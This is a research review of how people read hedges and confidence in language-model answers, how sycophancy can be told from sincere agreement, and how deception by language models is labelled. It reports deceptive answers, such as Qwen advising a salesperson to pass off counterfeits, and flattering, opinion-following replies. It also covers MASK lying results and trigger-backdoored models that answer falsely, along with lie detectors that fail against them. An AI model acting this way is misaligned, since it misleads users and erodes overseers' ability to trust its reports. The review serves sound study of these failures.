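Readers disagree a lot about what probability a hedge expresses. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five phrases that people interpret similarly enough across studies for doctors and intelligence analysts to use as a standard scale. "Possible" is one of the five, so the average interpretation of a phrase can apparently be similar across studies even when individual readers disagree about it.

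*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects average interpretations from older experiments, including these:

| Phrase | Average probability |
|---|---|
| "Sure" | 83% |
| "I have no doubt, I mean I'm sure it's" | 81% |
| "I could be mistaken but I'm sure it's" | 64% |
| "I can't say for sure, but I think it's" | 57% |
| "I'm not sure, but it may be" | 53% |
| "Not sure" | 42% |

Readers apparently leave about a one-in-six chance that someone who is "sure" is wrong, and adding "I have no doubt" doesn't reduce it. Admitting that one could be mistaken has a much larger effect. (The researchers converted some of their data from a seven-point scale, so the percentages are approximate.)

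Averages like these can hide how much readers differ. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four language models write 10,000 answers at five levels of confidence. Mechanical Turk workers, five per answer, then rated how confident each answer sounded from 0 to 100. The researchers identified workers who reliably followed the instruction to score refusals as 0, then discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from those workers' average for that confidence level.

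About two-thirds of the ratings would probably have passed the filter if everyone had rated like the reliable workers, but only 12,762 of 50,000 passed. Only 1,622 of the 10,000 answers kept the three ratings needed to stay in the test set. Carelessness explains some of the loss, since some workers gave refusals a score of 100. Some answers may also have sounded more or less confident than the model's target level. But the filter also removed ratings from readers who sincerely interpreted a phrase differently, so the final labels show more agreement than there was among the readers.

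Readers are also more likely to ignore a hedge in a language where hedging is common. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual people hard geography questions with the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The same people were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than its English translation. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a hedge in Japanese is probably weaker evidence that the author has doubts.

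Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on plain answers, with no expression of certainty, even more than on answers with words like "definitely". So an author can sound confident just by leaving out their doubts.

In the same study, three annotators per language rated the certainty of GPT-4o's answers as weak, moderate or strong. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.45 in English, close to what raters reach on politeness, and 0.26 in Mandarin. The annotators mostly agreed on which answers sounded doubtful, but not on whether the others sounded moderately sure or certain.

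### What a model's wording leaves out

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence without relying on its wording, because the model calculates a probability for each word it might write next. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this kind of confidence with readers' confidence. They gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and recorded the probability that each model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

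Each model then wrote an explanation of its answer. Readers saw the question and the explanation, but not the model's probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The whole study had 301 participants, who judged 40 answers each. The researchers compared readers and models on AUC and calibration error. AUC here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence and give larger groups more weight.

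Suppose a reader gives each of ten answers a 90% chance of being correct, and six are correct. She gives each of ten others a 50% chance, and five are correct. Her estimates are off by 30 points for the first group and 0 points for the second, so her calibration error, the average of the two, is 15 points.

Readers did much worse than the models on AUC:

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
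|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities helped show which answers were wrong, but readers didn't get most of this information from the explanations. Readers' calibration error was also larger than the models', mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers' calibration error was about 29 points, whether or not they thought they knew the subject.

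Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50–63% right. A reader who expected the models to do as well as they do on ordinary questions would have overestimated them. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

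### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' actual confidence. They also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and the expression of certainty, in about nine words.

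Readers' confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, as one would hope. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra words didn't help readers pick out correct answers. Their AUC on that task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version. In the lens model's terms, readers relied on length, a cue with no validity.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the judgements where the two already matched, with "I am not sure" paired with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. Readers still generally had a larger calibration error than the models.

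This was a simulation, and the participants had seen many explanations whose wording didn't match the model's confidence. People who used an assistant with dependable hedges might learn to rely on them more. Even then, they could know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions, and they were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

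The models in this study are old, but Tao and colleagues found a similar problem in newer ones. They used a program to convert the wording of each answer into a confidence score, then checked how well the score predicted whether the answer was correct. For GPT-5 mini, the AUC was 0.76 on one set of factual questions, but only 0.54 and 0.57 on two others. Telling the model to hedge when uncertain raised the three figures to 0.81, 0.60 and 0.67.

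Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may cause the mismatch between a model's wording and its probabilities. In this training, people choose between answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) supports this, finding that the people who make these choices are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that a model that has already written an answer may continue with whatever text best fits that answer, usually an argument for it.

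How assertive a model's text sounds can be almost unrelated to how confident the model is. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) used a program to score the assertiveness of explanations. The scores had a correlation of 0.55 with readers' impressions, but only 0.06 with the model's internal certainty.

### Belief and commitment in deceptive answers

In those studies, the models' wrong answers were mostly ordinary errors. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, studied answers that seemed intended to mislead, and asked the models about belief and commitment separately. After giving an answer, a model rated how firmly it could defend it if challenged, from "barely defensible" to "fully committed defense". It also rated how likely the answer was to be factually correct, from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct". Each scale had ten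 steps, which the researchers converted to scores from 0.05 to 0.95:

- **Belief–commitment gap** = commitment − belief. It is positive when a model rates an answer as more defensible than true.

The questions came from three collections. ThoughtCrime contains ethical dilemmas with two options, DeceptionBench puts the model in roles with a motive to deceive, and MASK tests honesty about factual claims. The researchers told the model to give a false answer in some conditions but not in others. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, classified each answer as deceptive or not, using the answer and the reasoning behind it but not the confidence ratings.

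In one case, Qwen3-32B played a salesperson selling a counterfeit luxury item. It recommended describing the item's appearance without naming the brand, so that customers would assume the item was genuine. It rated this answer 0.75 for commitment and 0.05 for belief.

These are the averages under the neutral instruction, which didn't ask for false answers:

| Model | Collection | Deceptive answers | Commitment | Belief | Gap | Gap in other answers |
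|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | DeceptionBench | 117 | 0.56 | 0.35 | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | MASK | 66 | 0.46 | 0.26 | +0.21 | −0.08 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | DeceptionBench | 151 | 0.61 | 0.58 | +0.03 | −0.17 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | MASK | 62 | 0.57 | 0.26 | +0.31 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeceptionBench | 66 | 0.51 | 0.48 | +0.02 | −0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MASK | 97 | 0.46 | 0.21 | +0.25 | −0.15 |
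| GPT-OSS-20B | DeceptionBench | 27 | 0.67 | 0.78 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MASK | 24 | 0.63 | 0.67 | −0.04 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeceptionBench | 7 | 0.78 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | MASK | 27 | 0.59 | 0.57 | +0.02 | −0.09 |

Commitment clearly exceeded belief in Qwen's deceptive answers, and in those of GLM and DeepSeek-R1 on MASK. On DeceptionBench, the gap was almost zero for GLM and DeepSeek-R1. The gap was negative or tiny for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but these two models gave too few usable deceptive answers for a reliable comparison.

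On DeceptionBench, Qwen's average commitment was lower for deceptive answers (0.56) than for the others (0.74), but its average belief was much lower (0.35 versus 0.81), which produced the gap. The gap therefore doesn't mean that models defend deceptive answers more firmly than honest ones.

All three models that the researchers asked for false answers showed a gap between commitment and belief. On the dilemmas, Qwen averaged 0.44 for commitment and 0.07 for belief when told to give a false answer that appeared honest. When the instruction also demanded maximum certainty, commitment rose to 0.85 and belief stayed low, at 0.05. But that instruction told the model to report the highest "confidence" category it could justify, and the answer form labelled the commitment rating "Confidence" and the belief rating "Truth Confidence", so Qwen may simply have been filling in the form as instructed.

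### What reported belief can show

The belief question also fits some answers badly, because a sales strategy or a choice between two emergency room patients can't be factually correct or incorrect. When a model rates such an answer "almost certainly incorrect", the rating may mean that the answer is the wrong thing to do. This can't fully explain the gap, which was at least as large on MASK, where the questions are mostly about facts.

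Asad and colleagues tested whether the low belief ratings were due only to the instructions or the role. They showed Qwen and GLM their own answers in a new conversation, with only the original question. Deceptive answers from the neutral condition still got average belief ratings of 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the other answers.

An overseer could therefore get some evidence of deception by asking a model how likely its answer is to be true. For Qwen, low belief separated deceptive answers from the rest with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, while low commitment had an AUC of only 0.72 to 0.73. For GLM, low belief had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.83. These scores measure agreement with GPT-5-Nano's labels, which may be wrong. On a sample of 600 answers, three other models agreed with those labels 70–82% of the time.

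The method also failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely in response to a trigger. One version of Qwen gave wrong answers to yes-or-no questions when the user's message contained a female name, and its ratings of its own belief in those answers averaged 0.87. Like a person's report, such a rating is only an answer to a question and doesn't establish what the model internally represents as true. The commitment rating is also only a prediction of whether a model would back down, because nobody challenged the models to find out.

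### How confident deceptive answers sound

Asad and colleagues recruited student volunteers from computer science, engineering and political science to judge these answers. In the first task, 22 annotators rated 231 answers for how confident the model sounded. Perceived confidence correlated with the model's reported commitment at only 0.32, so either one accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other. Perceived confidence was also higher on average than reported commitment, at 7.60 versus 6.56 on a ten-point scale.

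Answers that the annotators judged deceptive sounded about as confident as those they judged non-deceptive (7.44 against 7.85). The annotators had originally used a five-point scale, on which this is a difference of about a fifth of a point. A reader who hoped to catch deceptive answers by listening for doubt would have had little to go on. (The annotators could also read the model's reasoning, which ordinary users wouldn't see, so their judgements of deception didn't depend on the answer alone.)

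In a second task, annotators saw two answers to the same prompt, both of which GPT-5-Nano had labelled deceptive, and chose the one more likely to influence their own thinking. Fifteen annotators made 64 comparisons. In 13, the two answers had equal commitment ratings, and in another four the annotator found them equally convincing. In 37 of the remaining 47 (79%), the annotator chose the answer with the higher reported commitment. With so few comparisons, the true figure could plausibly be between 64% and 89%.

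This doesn't show that commitment made the answers persuasive, because one answer in each pair came from the original Qwen and the other from a version that the researchers had trained on about 22,000 examples of unethical choices. The retrained version tended to report higher commitment, but it also wrote shorter responses, and readers may have preferred its style for other reasons. Most of the comparisons also involved ethical dilemmas, where an answer can influence someone by making a good argument rather than by making them believe something false.

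A cleaner test would vary only how sure a single deceptive answer sounds, much as Steyvers and colleagues did with "I am not sure" and "I am sure". Readers from the general public would also be more informative than students who already know language models well.

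## Can readers tell sycophancy from sincere agreement?

Readers usually can't tell sycophancy from sincere agreement by reading a single reply, because the two can be identical word for word. Calling a reply sycophantic implies that its author would have answered differently to someone with other views, and one reply is no evidence of that. With a chatbot, anyone can test this by asking the same question again while stating a different view.

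Suppose Maya writes a weak essay that experienced teachers would give 4 out of 10. She pastes it into two chatbots and tells them she is proud of it, and both reply that it is excellent and deserves an 8. She then tries other introductions, each in a new conversation:

| What Maya tells the chatbot | Adaptive chatbot | Lenient chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| "I wrote this and I'm proud of it" | 8 | 8 |
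| "A stranger wrote this" | 4 | 8 |
| "I wrote this and I think it's poor" | 3 | 8 |

The adaptive chatbot's mark follows Maya's opinion, so its 8 was sycophantic. The lenient chatbot is a poor judge of essays, but it gives the same mark whoever asks. A rater who sees only the first replies can't tell flattery from poor judgement. Knowing the teachers' mark doesn't help, since both chatbots marked the essay four points too high.

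If the essay had deserved an 8, the adaptive chatbot might have given it an 8 whether Maya or a stranger asked. Its praise would then have looked sincere until Maya criticized her own work and the chatbot lowered its mark.

A chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, so comparing a single pair of its marks proves little. Honest people also adjust their praise to the person, and encourage a five-year-old more than an engineer for solving the same sum. A fair test therefore changes nothing about the user except their opinion.

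### Ruling out ignorance

A model may agree with a false claim because it lacks the correct answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* addressed this by using simple sums and facts, and keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. The researchers then added a user's claim. They labelled the answer sycophantic agreement if it repeated a false claim and genuine agreement if it repeated a true one. They varied praise separately, so a reply could flatter users while correcting them.

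This filter excludes mistakes like the lenient chatbot's. The "genuine" label is less reliable, because a model that agreed with every claim would also agree with the true ones.

The researchers also looked for differences inside the models. For each behaviour, they averaged a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) separately over examples with and without the behaviour, and treated the difference between the two averages as a direction. In Qwen3-30B's early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. By layer 25 the similarity was about 0.07. Adding the sycophantic direction to the activations changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 17 percentage points on average, and the rates of genuine agreement and praise by about one point at most.

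In these examples, sycophantic agreement always involved a false claim and genuine agreement a true one, so the direction for sycophantic agreement might partly represent falsehood. But if it represented falsehood in general, pushing a model along it should also have made the model reject true claims, which mostly didn't happen. If the two kinds of agreement really are separate in the model, answers that look the same to a reader can come from different processing. Praise also had a separate direction, so a reader who counts compliments may learn little about whether a model would agree with a false claim.

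### Separating pressure from evidence

A change of answer can also be reasonable. If Maya tells a chatbot that she expects a negotiation to succeed, her opinion is some evidence that it will. To allow for this, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, also gave models the same opinion from someone else. They asked for probabilities, such as the chance that a conversation would end in a certain way or that an action was moral. One version of each question contained no opinion, one attributed an opinion to a person with a common first name, and one began the opinion with "I believe". They measured how far each opinion moved the model's estimate, p:

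- **Shift** = log(p ÷ (1 − p)) with the opinion − log(p ÷ (1 − p)) without it.

The table applies each model's reported shift to a starting estimate of 50%, taking the logarithms as natural ones:

| Model | After another person's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
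| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

Eight points of GPT-4o mini's ten-point rise also appeared when the opinion was somebody else's, so a simple before-and-after test would have overstated its sycophancy by counting the whole rise. The two small Llama models shifted only when the opinion was the user's. The sizes of these shifts also depend on how the questions are asked. When the researchers sampled five answers per question instead of one, the smallest model's shift after the user's opinion fell by more than half.

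The comparison with another person isn't perfect. Users may know more about their own situation than a random acquaintance does, which would justify giving their views some extra weight. But mentioning only one outside opinion may hint that the user shares it, as Atwell and colleagues point out, so some of the eight points could be sycophancy.

They also checked whether the models' estimates were consistent with one another. A model gives its initial probability for an outcome, and says how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then fixes what its estimate should be once it has the evidence:

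- **Consistent estimate** = (a × b) ÷ (a × b + c × (1 − b)), where b is the initial probability, and a and c are the probabilities of the evidence if the outcome is true and if it is false.

If b is 0.5, a is 0.6 and c is 0.3, the consistent estimate is 0.67. A model that moves from 0.75 to 0.85 when the user agrees gets further from that estimate. One that moves from 0.55 to 0.65 gets closer, but for the wrong reason. Sycophancy can therefore make an answer more reasonable, just as a lie can turn out to be true, so readers can't detect it by judging whether the final answer is sensible.

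### The same act by a stranger and by the user

Many questions that people ask chatbots have no correct answer, but researchers can compare the replies with human verdicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit's readers had decided against every poster, but 11 language models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. That could be sycophancy, or the models could be more forgiving of everyone than Reddit's readers are.

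Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, therefore compared each model with itself. They gave seven models 200 posts from the same forum and asked for comments on "the narrator's actions", using five wordings and keeping the majority verdict. They then sent each post again as if the user had written it, with no instructions. GPT-4.1 labelled whether each reply implied that the person had acted wrongly. The percentages they report correspond to these counts for three of the models:

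| Model | Judged the narrator wrong | Of these, did not judge the user wrong | Judged only the user wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 175 | 81 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 143 | 58 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 188 | 52 | 0 |

If the changes were random, more of them should have gone in the other direction. One post came from a juror who had recognised the defendant as an old enemy, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when asked about the post's narrator, but when the user was the juror, it said the encounter must have been surprising and suggested that disclosing the connection might have helped.

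But the researchers asked for a comment on the narrator's actions and asked the user-facing model nothing, so some verdicts may be missing because nobody requested them. It would be fairer to ask "Was this wrong?" in both versions, though asking doesn't guarantee candour. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added "What do you think?" to users' messages, GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise rose from 7% to 15%.

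Li, Menon and colleagues also told the models how the user had been feeling. This comparison avoids the problem of the missing question, because both versions address the user without asking anything. On average across the seven models, the share of critical verdicts that disappeared rose by 12.9 percentage points when the user was described as lonely, 10.3 when distressed and 7.8 when joyful. In a second set of posts, which expressed unpopular opinions, the models often took no position when told that the user was unhappy.

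A reply that avoids judgement is especially hard to classify as sycophantic or sincere. A friend might reasonably comfort a lonely person today and criticise them tomorrow, so a reader who sees only the comforting reply can't tell whether the criticism would ever come.

### How far annotators agree

Batzner and colleagues criticize sycophancy research for leaving out human perception, and their criticism applies to most of these tests. They sorted earlier studies by five methods: giving the model a description of the user, asking it "Are you sure?", planting misleading keywords, pairing pictures with false statements, and having another model judge the replies. Only one of the studies used crowd workers, who rated the model's overall performance.

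The objection is fair if a study claims that people find chatbots sycophantic. It is weaker against the claim that a chatbot adapts its verdicts to its users, because even a large number of raters couldn't tell whether it does if they saw only the replies to Maya's proud message.

Some researchers have since asked people directly. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call a reply sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as an opinion or a hope. The reply must move towards that cue. This must also make the reply less sound, for example by leaving out a necessary correction. Three annotators, two of them authors of the paper, applied this rule to 48 invented exchanges:

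| Question | Pairs of annotators who agreed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user give a cue? | 80.6% | 0.46 |
| Did the reply move towards it? | 83.3% | 0.64 |
| Did this make the reply less sound? | 87.5% | 0.72 |
| Is the reply sycophantic? | 86.1% | 0.67 |

The annotators agreed least about the user's cue, which is odd because the cue seems the easiest thing to see. Alpha was low partly because most of the exchanges contained a cue. If the cue labels had been as evenly spread as the final labels, the same raw agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.54.

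The overall figure of 0.67 is probably too high. The researchers wrote the 48 exchanges themselves and made 14 of them clear cases of sycophancy, and two of the three annotators had helped develop the rule. The researchers describe the pilot as a feasibility test and don't claim that it validates the rule.

The rule also requires annotators to judge from a single reply whether the model shifted its answer. In one example, a user says their adviser is overreacting and asks whether an introduction is clear enough for a top conference. One reply recommends checking it again, while another agrees that the adviser is too cautious and says little revision is needed. The researchers count the second reply as sycophantic. But the example doesn't include the introduction, and if it was excellent, the model might have given the same reply to anyone. Annotators can see that the reply gives no grounds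 for its confidence, which is worth labelling but isn't the same as sycophancy.

Li, Barry and colleagues have an "indeterminate" label for such doubtful cases. They intended it for an exchange in which a user calls a paragraph elegant, if a little abstract, and the model agrees but adds a condition. Nobody can tell whether the praise was sound without the surrounding text. Sycophancy can also be unpleasant, and an annotator looking for compliments would then miss it. In another of their examples, a user is sure that everyone at a meeting disliked their idea, and the reply confirms it without considering other explanations.

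### Labels for excessive praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues asked a narrower question: whether a reply's praise was excessive for the person and what they had done. Two of the authors labelled 1,000 replies, and their Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance) was 0.74. Two schoolteachers with more than 30 years' experience, who received only a definition of praise, had a kappa of 0.58 with each other and an average of 0.45 with the authors.

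So people without training recognise something like the researchers' idea of excessive praise, but they set the threshold for it differently from the researchers. Teachers may have their own sense of how much encouragement is normal. Neither pair can claim the correct standard, since the researchers themselves describe the judgement as a matter of norms.

Context also affected the authors' labels. The amount of praise in a reply predicted them with an AUC of 0.85. Adding the quality of the user's contribution raised the AUC only to 0.86, but also adding how well that user would be expected to do raised it to 0.92. An annotator who sees only the reply could therefore guess many of these labels, but would make mistakes when the same words suit one person and not another.

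Even a perfect label for excessive praise wouldn't distinguish between the two chatbots that marked Maya's essay. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models praise nearly everything to a similar degree. By their formula, the most deserving tenth of contributions warranted almost 200 times as much praise as the least deserving tenth, yet GPT-5.4's average praise varied only about fourfold. A model might do this to please people, or because it can't tell good work from bad. To find out, one would have to ask it to assess the same work presented as someone else's.

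### How users say they catch flattery

Some users have discovered comparison tests for themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for discussions of flattery and excessive agreement. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, and read through relevant ones to find recurring themes. Users described several ways of detecting sycophancy, which differ in how much they prove:

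| What users do | What else could explain a suspicious result |
|---|---|
| Notice stock praise, such as "Perfect" or "Fantastic" | The model opens most replies this way, whatever follows |
| Suggest an idea they know is bad | The model can't recognise a bad idea |
| Consult another chatbot, a search engine or a book | The other source is harsher, or better informed |
| Ask again with a different slant | The model's answers vary at random |
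| Pose as a different person | The model's answers vary at random |

One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately suggested weak business ideas, and it supported them all. That was a good reason to stop relying on it, but a chatbot with no business sense would have done the same. Posing as someone else comes closer to testing for sycophancy, especially if the user does it several times.

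Noshin and colleagues report what users say they do, but nobody checked how often the users were right. The sample also favours people who noticed something, because someone who took the praise at face value had no reason to post about it. Some of those who noticed didn't mind, including people coping with trauma or isolation who wanted an affirming reply.

### Do people rate sycophantic replies as better?

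Cheng and colleagues tested how people respond to sycophantic advice in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 804 people read an account of a conflict and imagined they were the writer, whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then saw a reply that either took the writer's side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

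Participants in both experiments gave the sycophantic version higher ratings:

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

Participants who got the sycophantic version also felt more in the right, by 62% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in their own. In written comments, some called it "objective" or "fair", or said it gave an honest assessment. Such remarks were about as common for the sycophantic version as for the other.

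In the live experiment, neither version was objective, because the researchers had fixed both verdicts before the participants typed anything. Participants therefore couldn't tell from how objective the model seemed whether it had weighed their case. The result is weaker evidence about how people compare sycophancy with honest advice, because the opposing model was instructed to find fault. People might have liked a model that formed its own view as much as the flattering one, or more.

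The experiments also didn't include sincere agreement. They show that people prefer replies that support them, but not whether people can tell a model that supports everyone from one that happens to agree with them. Testing this would require two groups who are both told they were right, one by a model that supports everyone and the other by a model that would have given the same judgment if a stranger had asked about the case.

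Noshin and colleagues cite an experiment in which users trusted a very friendly chatbot less when it was also sycophantic, because they found the combination inauthentic.

### The person praised and the onlooker

Psychologists studied flattery between people long before chatbots existed. Li, Menon and colleagues take their definition of sycophancy from Edward Jones's theory of ingratiation (1966), which deals with how people adjust what they express to win someone's approval. One of his tactics is to praise a person's strengths and leave out the weaknesses. Another is to agree with the person's opinions, sometimes after a show of being gradually won over. These tactics often work only if the other person doesn't notice the adjustment. (Whether a chatbot can want approval is a separate question.)

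If Jones is right, recipients' labels will systematically miss the most successful flattery. Suppose Tom flatters Maya about her plan ten times and she sees through three of them. She will report those three and miss the seven that worked best. She also has a reason to believe him, since she wants her plan to be good.

Recipients may be even less guarded with a chatbot. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people generally don't think AI praise has a strategic motive. They also cite evidence that praise from a computer affects people's feelings and trust even when they recognise it as insincere. A recipient could therefore correctly label a reply as flattery and still rate its quality higher.

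An onlooker has no such stake in the praise, but knows less. A crowd annotator who reads "This is your best work yet" can't tell whether it is true, and may mistake deserved praise for fawning. The "won over" tactic is also hard for onlookers to judge. When a chatbot disagrees at first and then gives way, an annotator can't tell from the last reply alone whether the user offered a new argument or merely pushed.

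Researchers sometimes ask onlookers to imagine being the recipient, as Cheng and colleagues did in an experiment with imagined conflicts. Participants preferred the sycophantic reply as strongly as people discussing their own lives did, which suggests that imagined conflicts are a reasonable way to measure what people like. They may be a poor way to measure what people come to believe, because sycophantic replies increased people's sense of being in the right about twice as much in the imagined conflicts. The conflicts and the conversation format also differed, so imagination may not be the cause.

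Onlookers' labels are therefore useful for finding out whether praise sounds excessive to outsiders, and recipients' labels for finding out whether it pleased them. Onlookers can help identify sycophancy itself if they see more than one reply. Li, Menon and colleagues had three expert annotators label the position taken in each of 140 replies, some about a narrator and some addressed to the user. The annotators didn't have to guess whether a reply was sincere, because the evidence of sycophancy came from comparing the positions afterwards. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was above 0.70.

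## Can a language model's intent to deceive be labelled at all?

Researchers can often show that a language model's statement contradicts its other answers, but they can't yet show with much confidence that the model was trying to mislead anyone. For human texts, the best evidence of intent came from the writers themselves. Diplomacy players marked their own lies, and DeFaBel's writers reported what they believed.

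A model can answer the same questions, but its answer may not describe anything that existed when it wrote the earlier message. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* illustrates this with a guessing game. A user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then later asks which number it chose. Researchers can keep every run identical up to that question and randomly sample only the final answer. The model may then answer 7 in one run and 3 in another. Since its state before the question was the same in both runs, it can't have settled on 7 in one and 3 in the other.

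Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They compare a model's answers in different situations, read the reasoning it writes before answering, examine its activations, or check whether its other behaviour fits what it claims.

### MASK: contradictions under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare what a model says with and without a reason to lie. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has four steps:

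1. The researchers give the model a prompt that creates a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement.
2. They ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
3. Another language model reads each answer and notes which version of the fact it asserts, if any.
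4. A program compares the answer under pressure with the neutral answers and calls a contradiction a lie.

For the poverty rate, the possible results look like this:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest but inaccurate |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie, although true |
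| Above 5% | Avoids the question | Evasive |
| Inconsistent | Either | No belief |

MASK separates lying from being wrong, as the traditional definition of lying requires. It doesn't cover omissions. Its honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model that dodged every question would score 100%.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated labels agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. They also removed the pressure on GPT-4o and asked it whether its earlier answers had been true. Its replies matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive answers. This agreement shows that the labels are fairly consistent, but it is weak evidence of intent, because a model that had been writing fiction would also say afterwards that the fiction was false.

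MASK's definition of lying requires an intent to make someone believe the statement, but its procedure doesn't check for this intent. Instead, the researchers chose situations in which a false answer could plausibly deceive somebody. In some examples, they don't check what the model believes either. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK's six kinds of pressure prompt, one of which supplies the private facts. These examples have no neutral questions to check the model's beliefs, so labelling them requires assuming that the model believes those facts.

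Among ten models that Ren and colleagues list, the share of lies in early 2025 ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more. The scoring may explain part of that tendency, because smaller models gave inconsistent neutral answers more often, and MASK can't identify a lie without a consistent neutral answer to compare it with.

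More recently, Asad and colleagues gave 334 MASK questions to newer models without asking for false answers. They found deception in 27% of Qwen3-32B's answers, 22% of GLM-4.7-Flash's and 8% of GPT-OSS-20B's. Their labels came from a model that read the reasoning behind each answer, so these figures aren't comparable with MASK's own.

### Liars' Bench: statements against belief

Liars' Bench, a collection for testing lie detectors (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), defines lying without reference to intent. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition, under which an AI lies if "it states something it believes to be false". Labelling a lie therefore requires evidence of what the model stated and believed, but not of what it wanted a reader to think. As a result, the definition includes falsehoods that nobody was meant to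 believe and excludes true statements that mislead.

The researchers prompted some of the models in Liars' Bench to lie and trained others to do so. One trained model conceals its belief that the user is male. Others answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the message contains an irrelevant trigger, such as an informal greeting. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that the detectors Kretschmar and colleagues tested performed close to chance in many of these settings.

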